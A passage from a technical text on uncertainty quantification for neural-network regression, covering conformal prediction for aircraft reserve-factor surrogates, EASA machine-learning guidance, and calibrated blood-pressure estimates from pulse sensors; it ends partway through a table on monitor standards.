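$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(x)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The proof applies the slot argument from the section on measuring instruments to scores. Because the model did not train on any of the n + 1 cases, their scores are exchangeable too, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The interval contains Y exactly when the new score is at most Q, meaning its rank is k or lower. The probability of this is k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is at least (n + 1)(1 − α) and exceeds it by less than 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both limits. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower limit still holds when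 there are ties.

The quantile is called "corrected" because of the factor n + 1. With 20 calibration cases, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th score, which would give a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. The corrected quantile is the 20th score, which gives 20/21, or 95.2%. With 10,000 cases, the correction changes the rank only from 9,500 to 9,501, so for large calibration sets the global interval for the reserve factors is very close to a conformal one.

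The procedure also requires k ≤ n, because there are only n scores. For a 95% interval, this means 0.95(n + 1) ≤ n, or n ≥ 19. With exactly 19 cases, Q is the largest score and the coverage is 19/20. With 18 cases, k is 19, and the only interval with the guarantee is infinitely wide. The iron ore interval needed 39 values because it excluded a slot at each end. Absolute errors have no sign, so the interval here excludes only the slot above the largest score. A 99% interval needs 99 calibration cases, and a 99.9% interval needs 999.

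### Three scores

The guarantee holds for any score, even a poor one, but the score determines how wide the intervals are and how the width varies from case to case. Three are in common use:

| Score | Interval for a new case |
|---|---|
| Absolute error: \|y − ŷ\| | ŷ ± Q |
| Error divided by the predicted standard deviation: \|y − μ\|/σ | μ ± Qσ |
| Distance outside the predicted quantiles: the larger of q_low − y and y − q_high | q_low − Q to q_high + Q |

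With the absolute error, every case gets an interval of the same width. If the model also predicts a standard deviation, dividing the error by it makes the interval wider for cases with a larger predicted standard deviation. Q then multiplies the standard deviation, as the coverage factor does in the GUM, but it comes from observed errors instead of a Gaussian or a t distribution. If the model's standard deviations are all half as large as they should be, Q doubles and the intervals stay the same.

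Conformalised quantile regression, which Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2019, uses a score based on predicted quantiles. Suppose a network predicts quantiles of 1.00 and 1.20. A true value of 1.26 lies 0.06 outside the interval, so its score is 0.06. A true value of 1.15 lies 0.05 inside the nearer end, so its score is −0.05. Because scores can be negative, Q can be too, and the correction then narrows the intervals. Like the original interval, the corrected one can extend further on one side of the median than on the other.

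The roughness team's intervals for Rz covered too few cases, so this method would have widened them. Because the reported correction narrowed them instead, the team must have used another score or started from a different prediction.

### Coverage for each kind of case

The conformal guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 unit for 95% of panels and 3 units for the other 5%. A fixed interval with 95% coverage overall then extends 2.2 units either side of the prediction and covers 97% of the ordinary panels but only 54% of the difficult ones. The global interval may similarly cover too few of the stringers with the largest scatter. The corrected intervals for roundness, which had many rows of missing measurements, were an extreme case of this uneven coverage.

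A user would prefer 95% coverage for every combination of inputs. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a method's intervals contain Y with probability at least 1 − α at every x, for every possible distribution of the data. Then, whatever the actual distribution, their expected length is infinite at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly, which for continuous inputs such as loads means almost every x.

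The reason is that around any x there is a region so small that the available data will almost certainly miss it. Inside that region, Y could be spread over an enormous range without changing the data that the developer sees. The method has to give nearly the same intervals whether or not Y is spread that widely, so they must be wide enough for the enormous range.

Relaxing the requirement a little does not help much. In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani studied a weaker version, in which coverage must reach 1 − α only in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the cases. Intervals with overall coverage of 1 − αδ meet this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one group, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. Barber and her colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. To have 95% coverage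 in every possible tenth of the cases, a developer would need 99.5% intervals for all cases.

Coverage at a single point is an odd target for a surrogate model. If the stress calculation always returns the same reserve factor for the same 26 inputs, a finished interval at one point either always contains that value or never does. Coverage for groups of cases is more useful, and it is achievable if the developer names the groups in advance. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, which takes at least 19 calibration cases per group for a 95% interval. Lacasa and colleagues have about 800 combinations of categories, so calibrating each one would require 15,200 cases even if they were spread evenly.

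A more flexible method, which Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès published in 2025, guarantees coverage for many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as all panels on one stringer and all panels under high shear. In the same year, Konstantina Bairaktari, Jiayun Wu and Zhiwei Steven Wu extended such guarantees to groups that depend on the true value as well as the inputs. That would suit reserve factors, since the parts that are actually close to failure matter most. These guarantees are consistent with the impossibility theorem because they apply to a limited collection of groups, and a difficult group outside that collection can still have poor coverage.

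Coverage at each point is no easier to test than to guarantee. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, note that estimating it directly requires knowing the process that generated the data, which limits the estimate to synthetic examples. They also compared 13 measures of calibration on 26 datasets and found that the measures often disagree about the same result, so a developer can choose one that makes a model look good. For the reserve factors, engineers can run the original stress calculation on a stringer whose interval they doubt, for as many extra cases as computing time allows, which most users of machine learning cannot do.

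### One calibration set, used for years

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. A developer normally draws one set and then uses the same Q for every later prediction. If that set happens to contain few large errors, Q is too small, and the coverage stays too low for as long as the model is in use. For continuous scores, the coverage that results from a random calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k:

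| Calibration cases | Rank k | Average coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| 100 | 96 | 95.0% | 91.1% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,501 | 95.0% | 94.6% |

So 19 cases are enough for the guarantee, but they don't justify much confidence in the interval they produce. Choosing a higher rank reduces the harm from an unlucky calibration set, and the tolerance limits used for nuclear reactors are based on this idea.

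All of these figures assume exchangeability, which fails when conditions change. A new aircraft variant or a heavier payload may produce combinations of loads that were rare in the calibration set. Weighting the calibration scores by how much more common each kind of case has become can restore the guarantee, if those changes are known. Other methods adjust the interval width as true values arrive, but a designer who uses a surrogate to avoid the full calculation may never see those values.

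Design work can break exchangeability even when the aircraft stays the same. Suppose an engineer compares 100 designs with the same true reserve factor, and the network's errors on them are independent. Each design's true value has a 5% chance of being below its 95% lower limit. If the engineer picks the design with the highest prediction, the chance that its limit is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Optimisation software compares far more than 100 designs and favours those whose reserve factors the network overestimates. The selected designs are no longer like the calibration cases, so they should be checked with the full stress calculation.

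### The intersection of 28 intervals

For each reserve factor, Lacasa and colleagues compute 28 intervals: a global one, one that depends on the output, and one for each of the 26 inputs. Finally, they take the intersection, the range that all 28 share, and call this the "most conservative approach". In safety work, "conservative" means cautious, but taking the intersection is the opposite of cautious because the result can't be wider than the narrowest of the 28 intervals.

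The true value lies in the intersection only if it lies in every interval. If each of m intervals misses it with a probability of 5%, the probability that at least one misses is at most 0.05m, so

$$1 - 0.05\,m \;\le\; P(\text{all } m \text{ contain } Y) \;\le\; 0.95$$

The intersection of two 95% intervals has a guaranteed coverage of at least 90%, and the intersection of three has at least 85%. At 20 intervals this lower limit reaches zero, and at 28 it is negative and therefore uninformative. If the 28 intervals missed independently of each other, the coverage would be 0.95²⁸, or 24%. The real figure is probably much higher, though this is a guess, because the same prediction error decides whether each interval misses, so the misses will mostly coincide. Lacasa and colleagues report measured coverage for the individual intervals but not for the intersection, so they have no basis for calling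 the intersection a 95% interval.

The intersection's low coverage of difficult panels may be a bigger problem than its overall coverage. In the example with ordinary and difficult panels, the fixed interval extends 2.2 units on either side. Intervals calibrated separately would extend 1.96 units for ordinary panels and 5.88 for difficult ones, with 95% coverage for both. The intersection takes the smaller width each time, 1.96 for ordinary panels and 2.2 for difficult ones. Its overall coverage is still 93%, but its coverage of difficult panels is only 54%, the same as the fixed interval's, because it discards the extra width they need.

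A developer who wants the intersection can still make it valid. One way is to give each of the 28 intervals a miss probability of 0.05/28, which requires at least 559 calibration cases for every interval, and for every separate bin within an interval. A less demanding way is to treat the two ends of the intersection as predicted quantiles and apply conformalised quantile regression with a fresh calibration set. If the intersection is too narrow on average, the correction widens it and restores 95% coverage overall, although the difficult panels would still be covered less often than the others.

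### A limit on the unsafe side

If a network predicts too low a reserve factor, the engineer may add unnecessary material. If the prediction is too high, the part may be too weak. A two-sided interval treats these errors alike. When the score is the absolute error, the guarantee doesn't control how the misses divide between the two sides, so all of the 5% could be on the unsafe side. Intervals from signed errors, like those of Lacasa and colleagues, avoid this by leaving 2.5% on each side.

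A lower limit is the more direct solution. The score becomes ŷ − y, which is large when the prediction is too optimistic, and the limit is ŷ − Q, with Q chosen by the same rule as before. The true reserve factor is then at or above the limit with a probability of at least 95%. In the worked example, the 5% quantile of the errors was −0.045, so the 95% lower limit is the prediction minus 0.045. If the design rule requires a value of at least 1.00 on this scale, a part with a predicted value of 1.04 does not pass, because its lower limit is 0.995. A two-sided 95% interval would put the lower limit at the 2.5% quantile, which is more cautious than the stated 95%.

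A 95% lower limit does not restrict how far the true value falls below it in the remaining 5% of cases, and Lacasa and colleagues found rare errors in the dangerous direction that were much larger than expected under a Gaussian distribution. Engineers can choose a smaller α, but a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. They can also train the network on relative instead of absolute errors, as the group suggests, to give more weight to low reserve factors.

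The engineer must also decide what counts as one case. A panel has to survive every manoeuvre. If a panel has 1,000 load cases, each with its own 95% lower limit, about 50 of the true values will be below their limits on average. The engineer therefore needs a limit for the panel's smallest reserve factor. The score for a panel can be its smallest predicted value minus its smallest true value. Each panel then contributes one score, so the calibration set has far fewer cases than the database has rows.

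### What EASA asks for

The reserve factor study cites an early version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance for machine learning in aviation. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024 and describes it as the basis for its rulemaking on AI. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August.

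The request in Issue 02 that comes closest to the subject of intervals is an objective for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the generalisation gap G as the difference between the average error on the training data and the error to expect in operation. The developer should state a tolerance ε and a small probability δ such that

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1-\delta$$

where the probability is over possible training sets. This objective concerns an average error and doesn't prescribe an interval, a coverage or a method. A network could meet it and still give no uncertainty for an individual prediction.

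Classical theory provides a bound that depends on the size of the training set, |D|, and on the model's complexity, which it measures by a number called the VC dimension, d:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2|D|/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

With a million training cases, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.23. A model with a 5% error rate in training could still have a 28% error rate in operation. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data, and points to bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity.

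Coverage fits well here, because a developer can choose the miss rate of the intervals as the error. For independent held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality then puts the true miss rate at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

above the measured one, with confidence 1 − δ. For 11,000 cases and δ = 0.05 this is 1.2 percentage points. So a measured coverage of 95% supports a claim of at least 93.8% in operation, provided that the operating conditions match the test data.

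EASA also asks for three separate datasets, but names them differently from the reserve factor study. For EASA, developers use the validation set during training and keep the test set for verification, so what Lacasa and colleagues call a validation set is closer to EASA's test set. A developer who adds conformal prediction also needs a calibration set, because measuring coverage on the cases that determined Q would overstate it. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the other sets.

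EASA prefers real test data, but for surrogate models it accepts a test set that consists entirely of results from a high-fidelity model. This makes large test sets practical, but the 95% is then the probability that the interval contains the result of the full stress calculation, rather than the true value. Any error in that calculation, such as a wrong material property, affects the calibration and test cases in the same way, so it doesn't show up in the coverage and engineers have to account for it separately.

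Once a system is in use, its developer should record data that can reveal a shift in conditions, with target values, thresholds and evaluation periods set beforehand. Where the true values become known, the share that fall outside the intervals would be a natural quantity to monitor. The agency does not currently accept models that continue to learn in operation, and a method that keeps adjusting the width of its intervals might raise the same concern.

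The evidence a design tool needs depends on how much anyone relies on its output. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An engineer could therefore use the network to search thousands of load cases and confirm the chosen design with the full stress calculation. A poor interval would then mostly waste time, unless it led the engineer to leave the critical load case out of the final check.

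## Blood pressure estimated from a pulse sensor

The intervals for aircraft parts relied on a calibration set that resembles future cases. This is harder to achieve with people, because a model that works well on the patients in its training data may do much worse on a new patient. A European metrology project called QUMPHY studied this problem using networks that estimate blood pressure from a photoplethysmogram (PPG). A pulse oximeter or smartwatch records this signal by shining light into the skin and measuring how much passes through or comes back. The signal follows the volume of blood under the skin at each heartbeat rather than its pressure, so the network has to infer the pressure from the shape and timing of the pulse.

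*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the main ways of quantifying the uncertainty of such estimates. A journal version (Bench, Aston and colleagues, 2026) appeared under the same title in *Machine Learning: Health*. Harris and colleagues used the comparison as the basis for recommendations in their July 2026 guide.

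### The same patients or new ones

The data come from VitalDB, a collection of recordings from surgical patients. A finger sensor recorded the PPG during each operation while an arterial line measured the true pressure. Each case is a 10-second segment with 1,250 readings. The networks predict the systolic pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) and the diastolic pressure (the minimum between beats). In these patients, systolic pressure averages 115 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) with a standard deviation of 19, and diastolic pressure averages 63 with a standard deviation of 12.

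Bench and colleagues ran two tests. In the same-patient test, all 1,293 patients appear in the training, calibration and test sets, with different segments in each. In the new-patient test, the sets contain different people: 1,158 for training, 90 for validation, 45 for calibration and 144 for the final test. Researchers in the field call these tests "calib" and "calibfree". The names refer to adjusting a device to its owner, not to calibrating uncertainties.

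They used two convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along the signal: a large residual network (ResNet, specifically XResNet1d50) and a simpler one-dimensional version of AlexNet. When the test patients also appeared in the training data, the lowest average error for systolic pressure was 8.4 mmHg with ResNet and 10.2 mmHg with AlexNet. With new patients, it was 12.3 and 12.4 mmHg. The larger network's advantage almost disappeared, probably because much of it came from recognising individual patients.

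Always guessing the median of the training set, without using the sensor, would give an average error of 14.9 mmHg. On a new patient, the sensor reduces that error by only about 17%. The same-patient test may overstate the accuracy even of a watch that its owner has calibrated with a cuff, because each patient's recordings last less than an hour and a half on average, and a watch has to work on other days.

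### Five networks, or one network fifty times

A single network trained with the Gaussian loss from the roughness study predicts a mean and a variance, but the variance covers only the scatter of individual cases. To include uncertainty about the network itself, Bench and colleagues used two methods that make several predictions for the same segment.

A deep ensemble, introduced in the first section, is a group of networks that are each trained from a different random starting point. Bench and colleagues trained five networks with the same design and data.

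Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random set of the network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in the Monte Carlo version they leave it on, so each run on the same segment gives a slightly different output. Bench and colleagues ran each segment 50 times, with a dropout rate of 5% for ResNet and 20% for AlexNet.

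Both methods produce M means and M variances, and the same formula combines them:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where μ* is the average of the means. This is the variance split from the first section, with a handful of networks in place of all plausible parameter settings. Because the second term measures deviations from the average of the same few means, it is too small by a factor of (M − 1)/M on average. With five networks, that is a fifth.

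The epistemic part should grow when the network is applied to unfamiliar patients, and it does. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks on VitalDB patients and tested the ensembles on other collections. For systolic pressure, the standard deviation between the five networks' predictions rose from 4.0 mmHg on VitalDB to 10.7 mmHg on 2.1-second recordings from people with cardiovascular disease.

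Dropout requires training only one network, but its variants all come from that network and may be too similar. Separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions. Harris and colleagues describe this explanation as a hypothesis, and neither method is consistently better in the blood pressure results. In practice, the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the uncertainty rise and fall together more than they should, so a large epistemic part is not a reliable sign that more data would help.

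### Two members that disagree

Harris and colleagues wrongly describe the mixture of the members' Gaussians as Gaussian. A mixture is the distribution of a value drawn from the Gaussian of a randomly chosen member. It is easy to confuse with the average of two independent Gaussian variables, which is Gaussian.

Take an ensemble with two equally weighted members. One predicts 110 ± 5 mmHg and the other 140 ± 5, where the second number is the standard deviation. The mean is 125. The aleatoric variance is 25 and the epistemic variance is 15², or 225, which makes a total of 250 and a standard deviation of 15.8. A report of "125 ± 15.8" is correct as a mean and a standard deviation, but a reader who takes it for a Gaussian gets the wrong probabilities:

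| | Gaussian, 125 ± 15.8 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 120 to 130 | 25% | 2% |
| Probability of 140 or more | 17% | 25% |
| Probability of 150 or more | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Central 95% interval | 94 to 156 | 102 to 148 |

The Gaussian puts a quarter of its probability in a range to which both members assign very little probability. It understates the chance of 140 or more and overstates the chance of 150 or more, so a wider interval would not correct the Gaussian.

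Two equally weighted Gaussians with the same standard deviation form two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. On the VitalDB patients, the networks' predictions differed by about 4 mmHg and the scatter of individual cases was much larger, so merging the predictions into one Gaussian probably did little harm. On the short recordings from people with cardiovascular disease, the predictions differed by 10.7 mmHg, close to the standard deviation of 12.6 mmHg that a single network predicted, so merging was riskier.

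The easiest remedy is to keep the mixture. Its distribution function is the average of the members' distribution functions, so the probability of 140 or more is the average of the members' probabilities. A few lines of code can find the quantiles, and the members don't need retraining.

This doesn't help if the two peaks are in the data. Suppose the same pulse shape occurs in one group of patients with pressures near 110 and in another with pressures near 140. The Gaussian loss then pushes every member towards 125 ± 15.8, and the members agree with one another. A mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994, can learn the two groups. For each input it outputs several means μₖ, standard deviations σₖ and weights wₖ that add up to 1, and its loss is

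$$L = -\log \sum_k w_k\, N(y;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where N is the Gaussian density at the observed value y. As with a single Gaussian, this loss can fall without limit on memorised training values, so developers usually set a minimum for each σₖ.

### Scores for variances, intervals and distributions

The methods in the comparison do not all report uncertainty in the same form, and each form has its own measure of quality.

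The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) judges variances. Bench and colleagues sort the test cases by predicted variance and divide them into 15 equal groups. In each group they compare the root mean predicted variance, RMV, with the root-mean-square error, RMSE:

$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_i - \mathrm{RMSE}_i|}{\mathrm{RMV}_i}$$

If a group has a predicted standard deviation of 10 mmHg and a typical error of 12 mmHg, it contributes 0.2 to the average. An ENCE of zero is ideal. A few very large errors can dominate the result. For a nearly calibrated model, the ENCE also grows with the number of groups, so values from studies with different groupings aren't comparable.

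The measure for intervals is coverage, known in this literature as the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). Bench and colleagues divide it by the claimed probability, so their ideal value is 1. The average width of the intervals should be reported with coverage. A program that ignored the sensor and always gave 115 ± 19 would have roughly correct coverage and an ENCE near zero on these patients, and only the width would show that its predictions didn't distinguish between patients.

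The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution. It compares the predicted distribution function F with a step from 0 to 1 at the true value y:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}(t\ge y)\big)^2\,dt = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau\big(y, q(\tau)\big)\,d\tau$$

Here L is the pinball loss from the roughness study, so the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. It has the same unit as the predicted quantity, and lower is better. If the prediction is a single value with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute error. Like the Gaussian loss, the CRPS is a proper scoring rule.

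These measures differ greatly in their sensitivity to a wrong variance. If the errors are Gaussian and a model's standard deviations are all 20% too small, the interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean covers 58% of outcomes instead of 68%, and the ENCE is 0.25. But the CRPS is only 1% worse than with the correct standard deviations.

### The winner depends on the measure

The following results are for systolic pressure with ResNet. The intervals have claimed probabilities of 68.3% and 95.4%. They either extend one and two standard deviations either side of the mean or run between the corresponding quantiles. "Rescaled" means multiplying every predicted variance by a single factor, chosen to make the variances match the squared errors on the calibration set. "Conformal" means conformalised quantile regression from the previous section, which also works on quantiles calculated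 from a Gaussian.

**Same patients**

| Method | Average error (mmHg) | Coverage, 1 SD | Coverage, 2 SD | ENCE | CRPS (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.28 | 65.5% | 92.8% | 0.133 | 6.63 |
| Dropout | 8.38 | 74.1% | 96.2% | 0.062 | 5.99 |
| Ensemble | 8.64 | 75.6% | 96.9% | 0.103 | 6.18 |
| Quantile regression | 9.38 | 65.2% | 93.6% | 0.139 | 6.73 |
| Ensemble, rescaled | 8.64 | 70.4% | 95.1% | 0.082 | 6.16 |
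| Quantile regression, rescaled | 9.38 | 71.1% | 95.2% | 0.027 | 6.71 |
| Single network, conformal | 9.28 | 68.3% | 95.5% | 0.073 | 6.62 |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 9.38 | 67.0% | 95.3% | 0.093 | 6.72 |

**New patients**

| Method | Average error (mmHg) | Coverage, 1 SD | Coverage, 2 SD | ENCE | CRPS (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.41 | 64.9% | 94.1% | 0.109 | 8.81 |
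| Dropout | 12.54 | 67.4% | 95.5% | 0.058 | 8.85 |
| Ensemble | 12.32 | 68.3% | 95.9% | 0.041 | 8.71 |
| Quantile regression | 12.59 | 64.9% | 94.8% | 0.099 | 8.91 |
| Ensemble, rescaled | 12.32 | 63.5% | 93.8% | 0.107 | 8.72 |
| Quantile regression, rescaled | 12.59 | 63.7% | 93.8% | 0.112 | 8.92 |
| Single network, conformal | 12.41 | 58.9% | 95.2% | 0.231 | 8.88 |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 12.59 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 0.173 | 8.95 |

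(Results from the 2025 preprint, with coverage ratios converted to percentages. For quantile regression and the conformal methods, the average error, ENCE and CRPS come from the inner interval.)

With the same patients, dropout has the smallest average error and the best CRPS, the conformal single network has the best coverage at one standard deviation, and rescaled quantile regression has by far the best ENCE. The CRPS agrees with the average error because the two are nearly proportional. If a Gaussian prediction is correct, its expected CRPS is 0.71 times its expected absolute error, and in the results of Bench and colleagues the ratio is between 0.70 and 0.72 for both networks, both tests and both pressures. The CRPS therefore adds almost no information to the average error here, while coverage and the ENCE depend mainly on whether the variances are the right size.

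A developer who relies on only one measure can choose a poor model. Bench and colleagues selected models by their average ENCE for the two pressures. In the same-patient test, AlexNet with quantile regression, recalibrated with isotonic regression, had the best average. Its average error for systolic pressure was 10.5 mmHg, a quarter more than that of ResNet with dropout.

When the patients are the same, the one-standard-deviation intervals from dropout and the ensemble contain the true value too often. This is likely because averaging several predictions reduces the error, while the formula for the total variance starts from variances that match the errors of the individual predictions and then adds the disagreement between them.

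With new patients, the ensemble is best or tied for best on almost every measure, without correction. But the average errors of the eight methods are within 0.3 mmHg of one another, and the test set has only 144 people. For diastolic pressure, the order changes again. Quantile regression has the smallest average error, 7.8 mmHg, and dropout has the best ENCE.

### Quantiles turned into Gaussians

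The ENCE is calculated from a variance, which quantile regression doesn't output. To include quantile regression in the comparison, Bench and colleagues assumed a Gaussian distribution, took the midpoint of an interval as the mean, and calculated the standard deviation from the interval's width.

If the prediction is skewed, however, each interval gives a different Gaussian. The quantile network predicts five values, at the 2.3%, 15.9%, 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% levels. For one segment, they might be 100, 108, 118, 132 and 156 mmHg. The inner interval, 108 to 132, then gives a Gaussian with mean 120 and standard deviation 12, while the outer interval, 100 to 156, gives one with mean 128 and standard deviation 14. Neither mean equals the predicted median of 118. The chance of 140 or more is 5% under the first Gaussian and 20% under the second. The 20% figure contradicts the network's quantiles,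 which put only 15.9% of the probability above 132.

The real results also show the effect. For new patients, ResNet with quantile regression has an average systolic error of 12.59 mmHg using the midpoint of the inner interval and 12.93 mmHg using the midpoint of the outer one. Bench and colleagues did not use the predicted median, which the pinball loss trains to minimize the average error, because they wanted to compare means across all the methods. They suspect that the Gaussian assumption fails for large errors, where the converted uncertainties were too small.

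Converting the other methods' predictions to quantiles avoids the problem. A Gaussian, a mixture or a set of random draws has quantiles at any level, so every method can be compared by its pinball loss at the five levels, without assuming a distribution shape for the quantile network. Twice a weighted average of those five losses roughly approximates the CRPS. The methods can't be compared by variance in the same way, because distributions with very different variances can share the same few quantiles.

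### Recalibration with 45 patients

Recalibration worked as intended for the same patients but mostly made coverage worse for new ones. Rescaling reduced the ensemble's coverage at one standard deviation from 68.3% to 63.5%. The conformal correction reduced the single network's coverage from 64.9% to 58.9%, although it improved coverage at two standard deviations from 94.1% to 95.2%. Bench and colleagues had not expected this from methods designed to give the claimed coverage. They suggest that the calibration and test patients were too different, but do not rule out a fault in the implementation. They do not conclude definitively which method is best for new patients.

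The small number of patients could explain the drops in coverage. The calibration set has 16,200 segments but only 45 patients, with 360 segments each. If a network reads 15 mmHg too low for one patient, it probably does so in most of that patient's segments. If all 73,800 segments in the calibration and test sets were independent, chance would move the coverage at one standard deviation by only about 0.4 percentage points. But if coverage varied between patients with a standard deviation of 20 points, the coverage for the 45 calibration patients and the 144 test patients would typically differ by 3.4 points, and drops of 5 or 6 points wouldn't be surprising.

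The corrections are all fitted to data from the same 45 people, so it also makes sense that they fail in the same direction. The ensemble's errors, relative to its predicted uncertainties, must have been smaller on those people than on the test patients. Judging by the lost coverage, rescaling shrank the ensemble's standard deviations by about 9%.

To solve this, a developer needs more patients or has to treat each patient as one case. More segments from the same patients would not help. Choosing one segment at random from each of the 45 patients gives 45 scores that are exchangeable with the score of a new patient from the same population. Those scores are enough for a valid 95% interval, but the interval's actual coverage would vary a lot from one calibration set to another.

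The follow-up study reached a more favourable verdict on recalibration. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained ResNet on the new-patient split, again with 45 patients for calibration, and tested it on four outside collections: intensive-care recordings, a very large hospital collection with 10,793 people, a laboratory study of 40 mostly healthy people, and the short recordings from people with cardiovascular disease. They used the Winkler score, which for an interval from L to U with a claimed probability of 1 − α is

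$$(U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\times\,\text{(distance of } y \text{ outside the interval)}$$

The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α. It increases with the interval's width and with how far the true value falls outside it. A conformal correction improved the ensemble's score for systolic pressure on the short recordings from 99.6 to 89.1 mmHg, averaged over intervals of one and two standard deviations.

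The two findings are compatible, because the initial uncertainties of the networks in the follow-up were much too small. On the VitalDB test patients, a network without dropout gave an average standard deviation of 10.9 mmHg, but its average error was 12.8 mmHg, which for Gaussian errors corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 mmHg. When the uncertainties are this far off, even a correction based on 45 people helps. The ensemble of Bench and colleagues already had the right coverage, so the correction could add little except the peculiarities of those 45 people. The difference in initial uncertainties may have arisen because Moulaeifard and colleagues chose when to stop training by the average error, which ignores the variances, while Bench and colleagues used the loss.

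Recalibration mattered most for networks that were trained with squared error and had no variance output. Their only measure of uncertainty was the disagreement between dropout runs, which reflects uncertainty about the average response but leaves out the scatter of individual cases. On the VitalDB test patients, a conformal correction improved these networks' Winkler score for systolic pressure at two standard deviations from 403 to 82 mmHg.

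None of these methods increased the predicted uncertainty enough to match the larger errors on unfamiliar patients. On the short recordings, the average systolic error of the network without dropout rose by half, from 12.8 to 19.3 mmHg, while its predicted standard deviation rose by only 15%, from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg. A factor learned on VitalDB can't correct for a change that appears only in other data. For ensembles trained with squared error, rescaling and conformal correction made the scores on the short recordings substantially worse.

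### A decision at 140 mmHg

The clinician in the first section had to decide whether a quantity exceeds a limit. For blood pressure, Harris and colleagues use the limits in the 2024 European Society of Cardiology guidelines, which define hypertension as a systolic pressure of at least 140 mmHg or a diastolic pressure of at least 90 mmHg. If the interval includes the limit, Harris and colleagues suggest collecting more information, for example with a more accurate device.

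Whether a follow-up is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the pressure is above the limit, and on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Suppose that missing a case of hypertension is four times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. If an unnecessary follow-up counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − p with a follow-up and 4p without one, so the follow-up is worthwhile if p is above 20%. For the ensemble whose members predict 110 ± 5 and 140 ± 5, p is 17% under the merged Gaussian and 25% under the mixture, so the follow-up is worthwhile only under the mixture, although both distributions have the same mean and variance.

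For new patients, the sensor can seldom establish with confidence that blood pressure is above 140 mmHg. An average error of 12.3 mmHg corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15.4 mmHg if the errors are Gaussian. A central 95% interval then extends about 30 mmHg either side of the prediction, so it lies wholly above 140 only if the prediction is above 170. Repeating the measurement with the same sensor reduces the part of the error that changes between readings but not the part that stays the same for that patient, so a cuff reading is more useful.

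Correct coverage overall can also hide poor coverage of people with high blood pressure, who matter most when screening for hypertension. A network that learns little from the signal keeps its predictions close to the average of 115. If the pressures and predictions are jointly Gaussian, with the standard deviations above, a patient whose true systolic pressure is 160 gets a prediction of about 130 on average. The 95% interval then includes the true value for only about half of these patients. The 95% applies to everyone with the same prediction, and most people with a prediction of 130 have a true pressure well below 160.

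Hypertension is defined by limits on both systolic and diastolic pressure, and separate intervals for the two don't determine the probability that at least one is above its limit. If each has a 20% chance of being above its limit, that probability is 36% when they are independent and 20% when they always exceed their limits together. The networks with Gaussian outputs treat the two pressures as independent, but high systolic and high diastolic pressures often occur in the same person, so this assumption would probably exaggerate the risk.

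### What blood pressure standards count

Standards for blood pressure monitors also differ in how they summarise errors. The 2018 edition of the international standard ISO 81060-2 limits the mean error to 5 mmHg in either direction and the standard deviation of the errors to 8 mmHg. The British Hypertension Society's 1990 protocol, revised in 1993, instead grades monitors from A to D by how many readings fall within 5, 10 and 15 mmHg of the reference. In 2018, American, European and ISO experts agreed on a universal standard intended to replace such older protocols.

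| | Within 5 mmHg | Within 10 mmHg | Within 15 mmHg |
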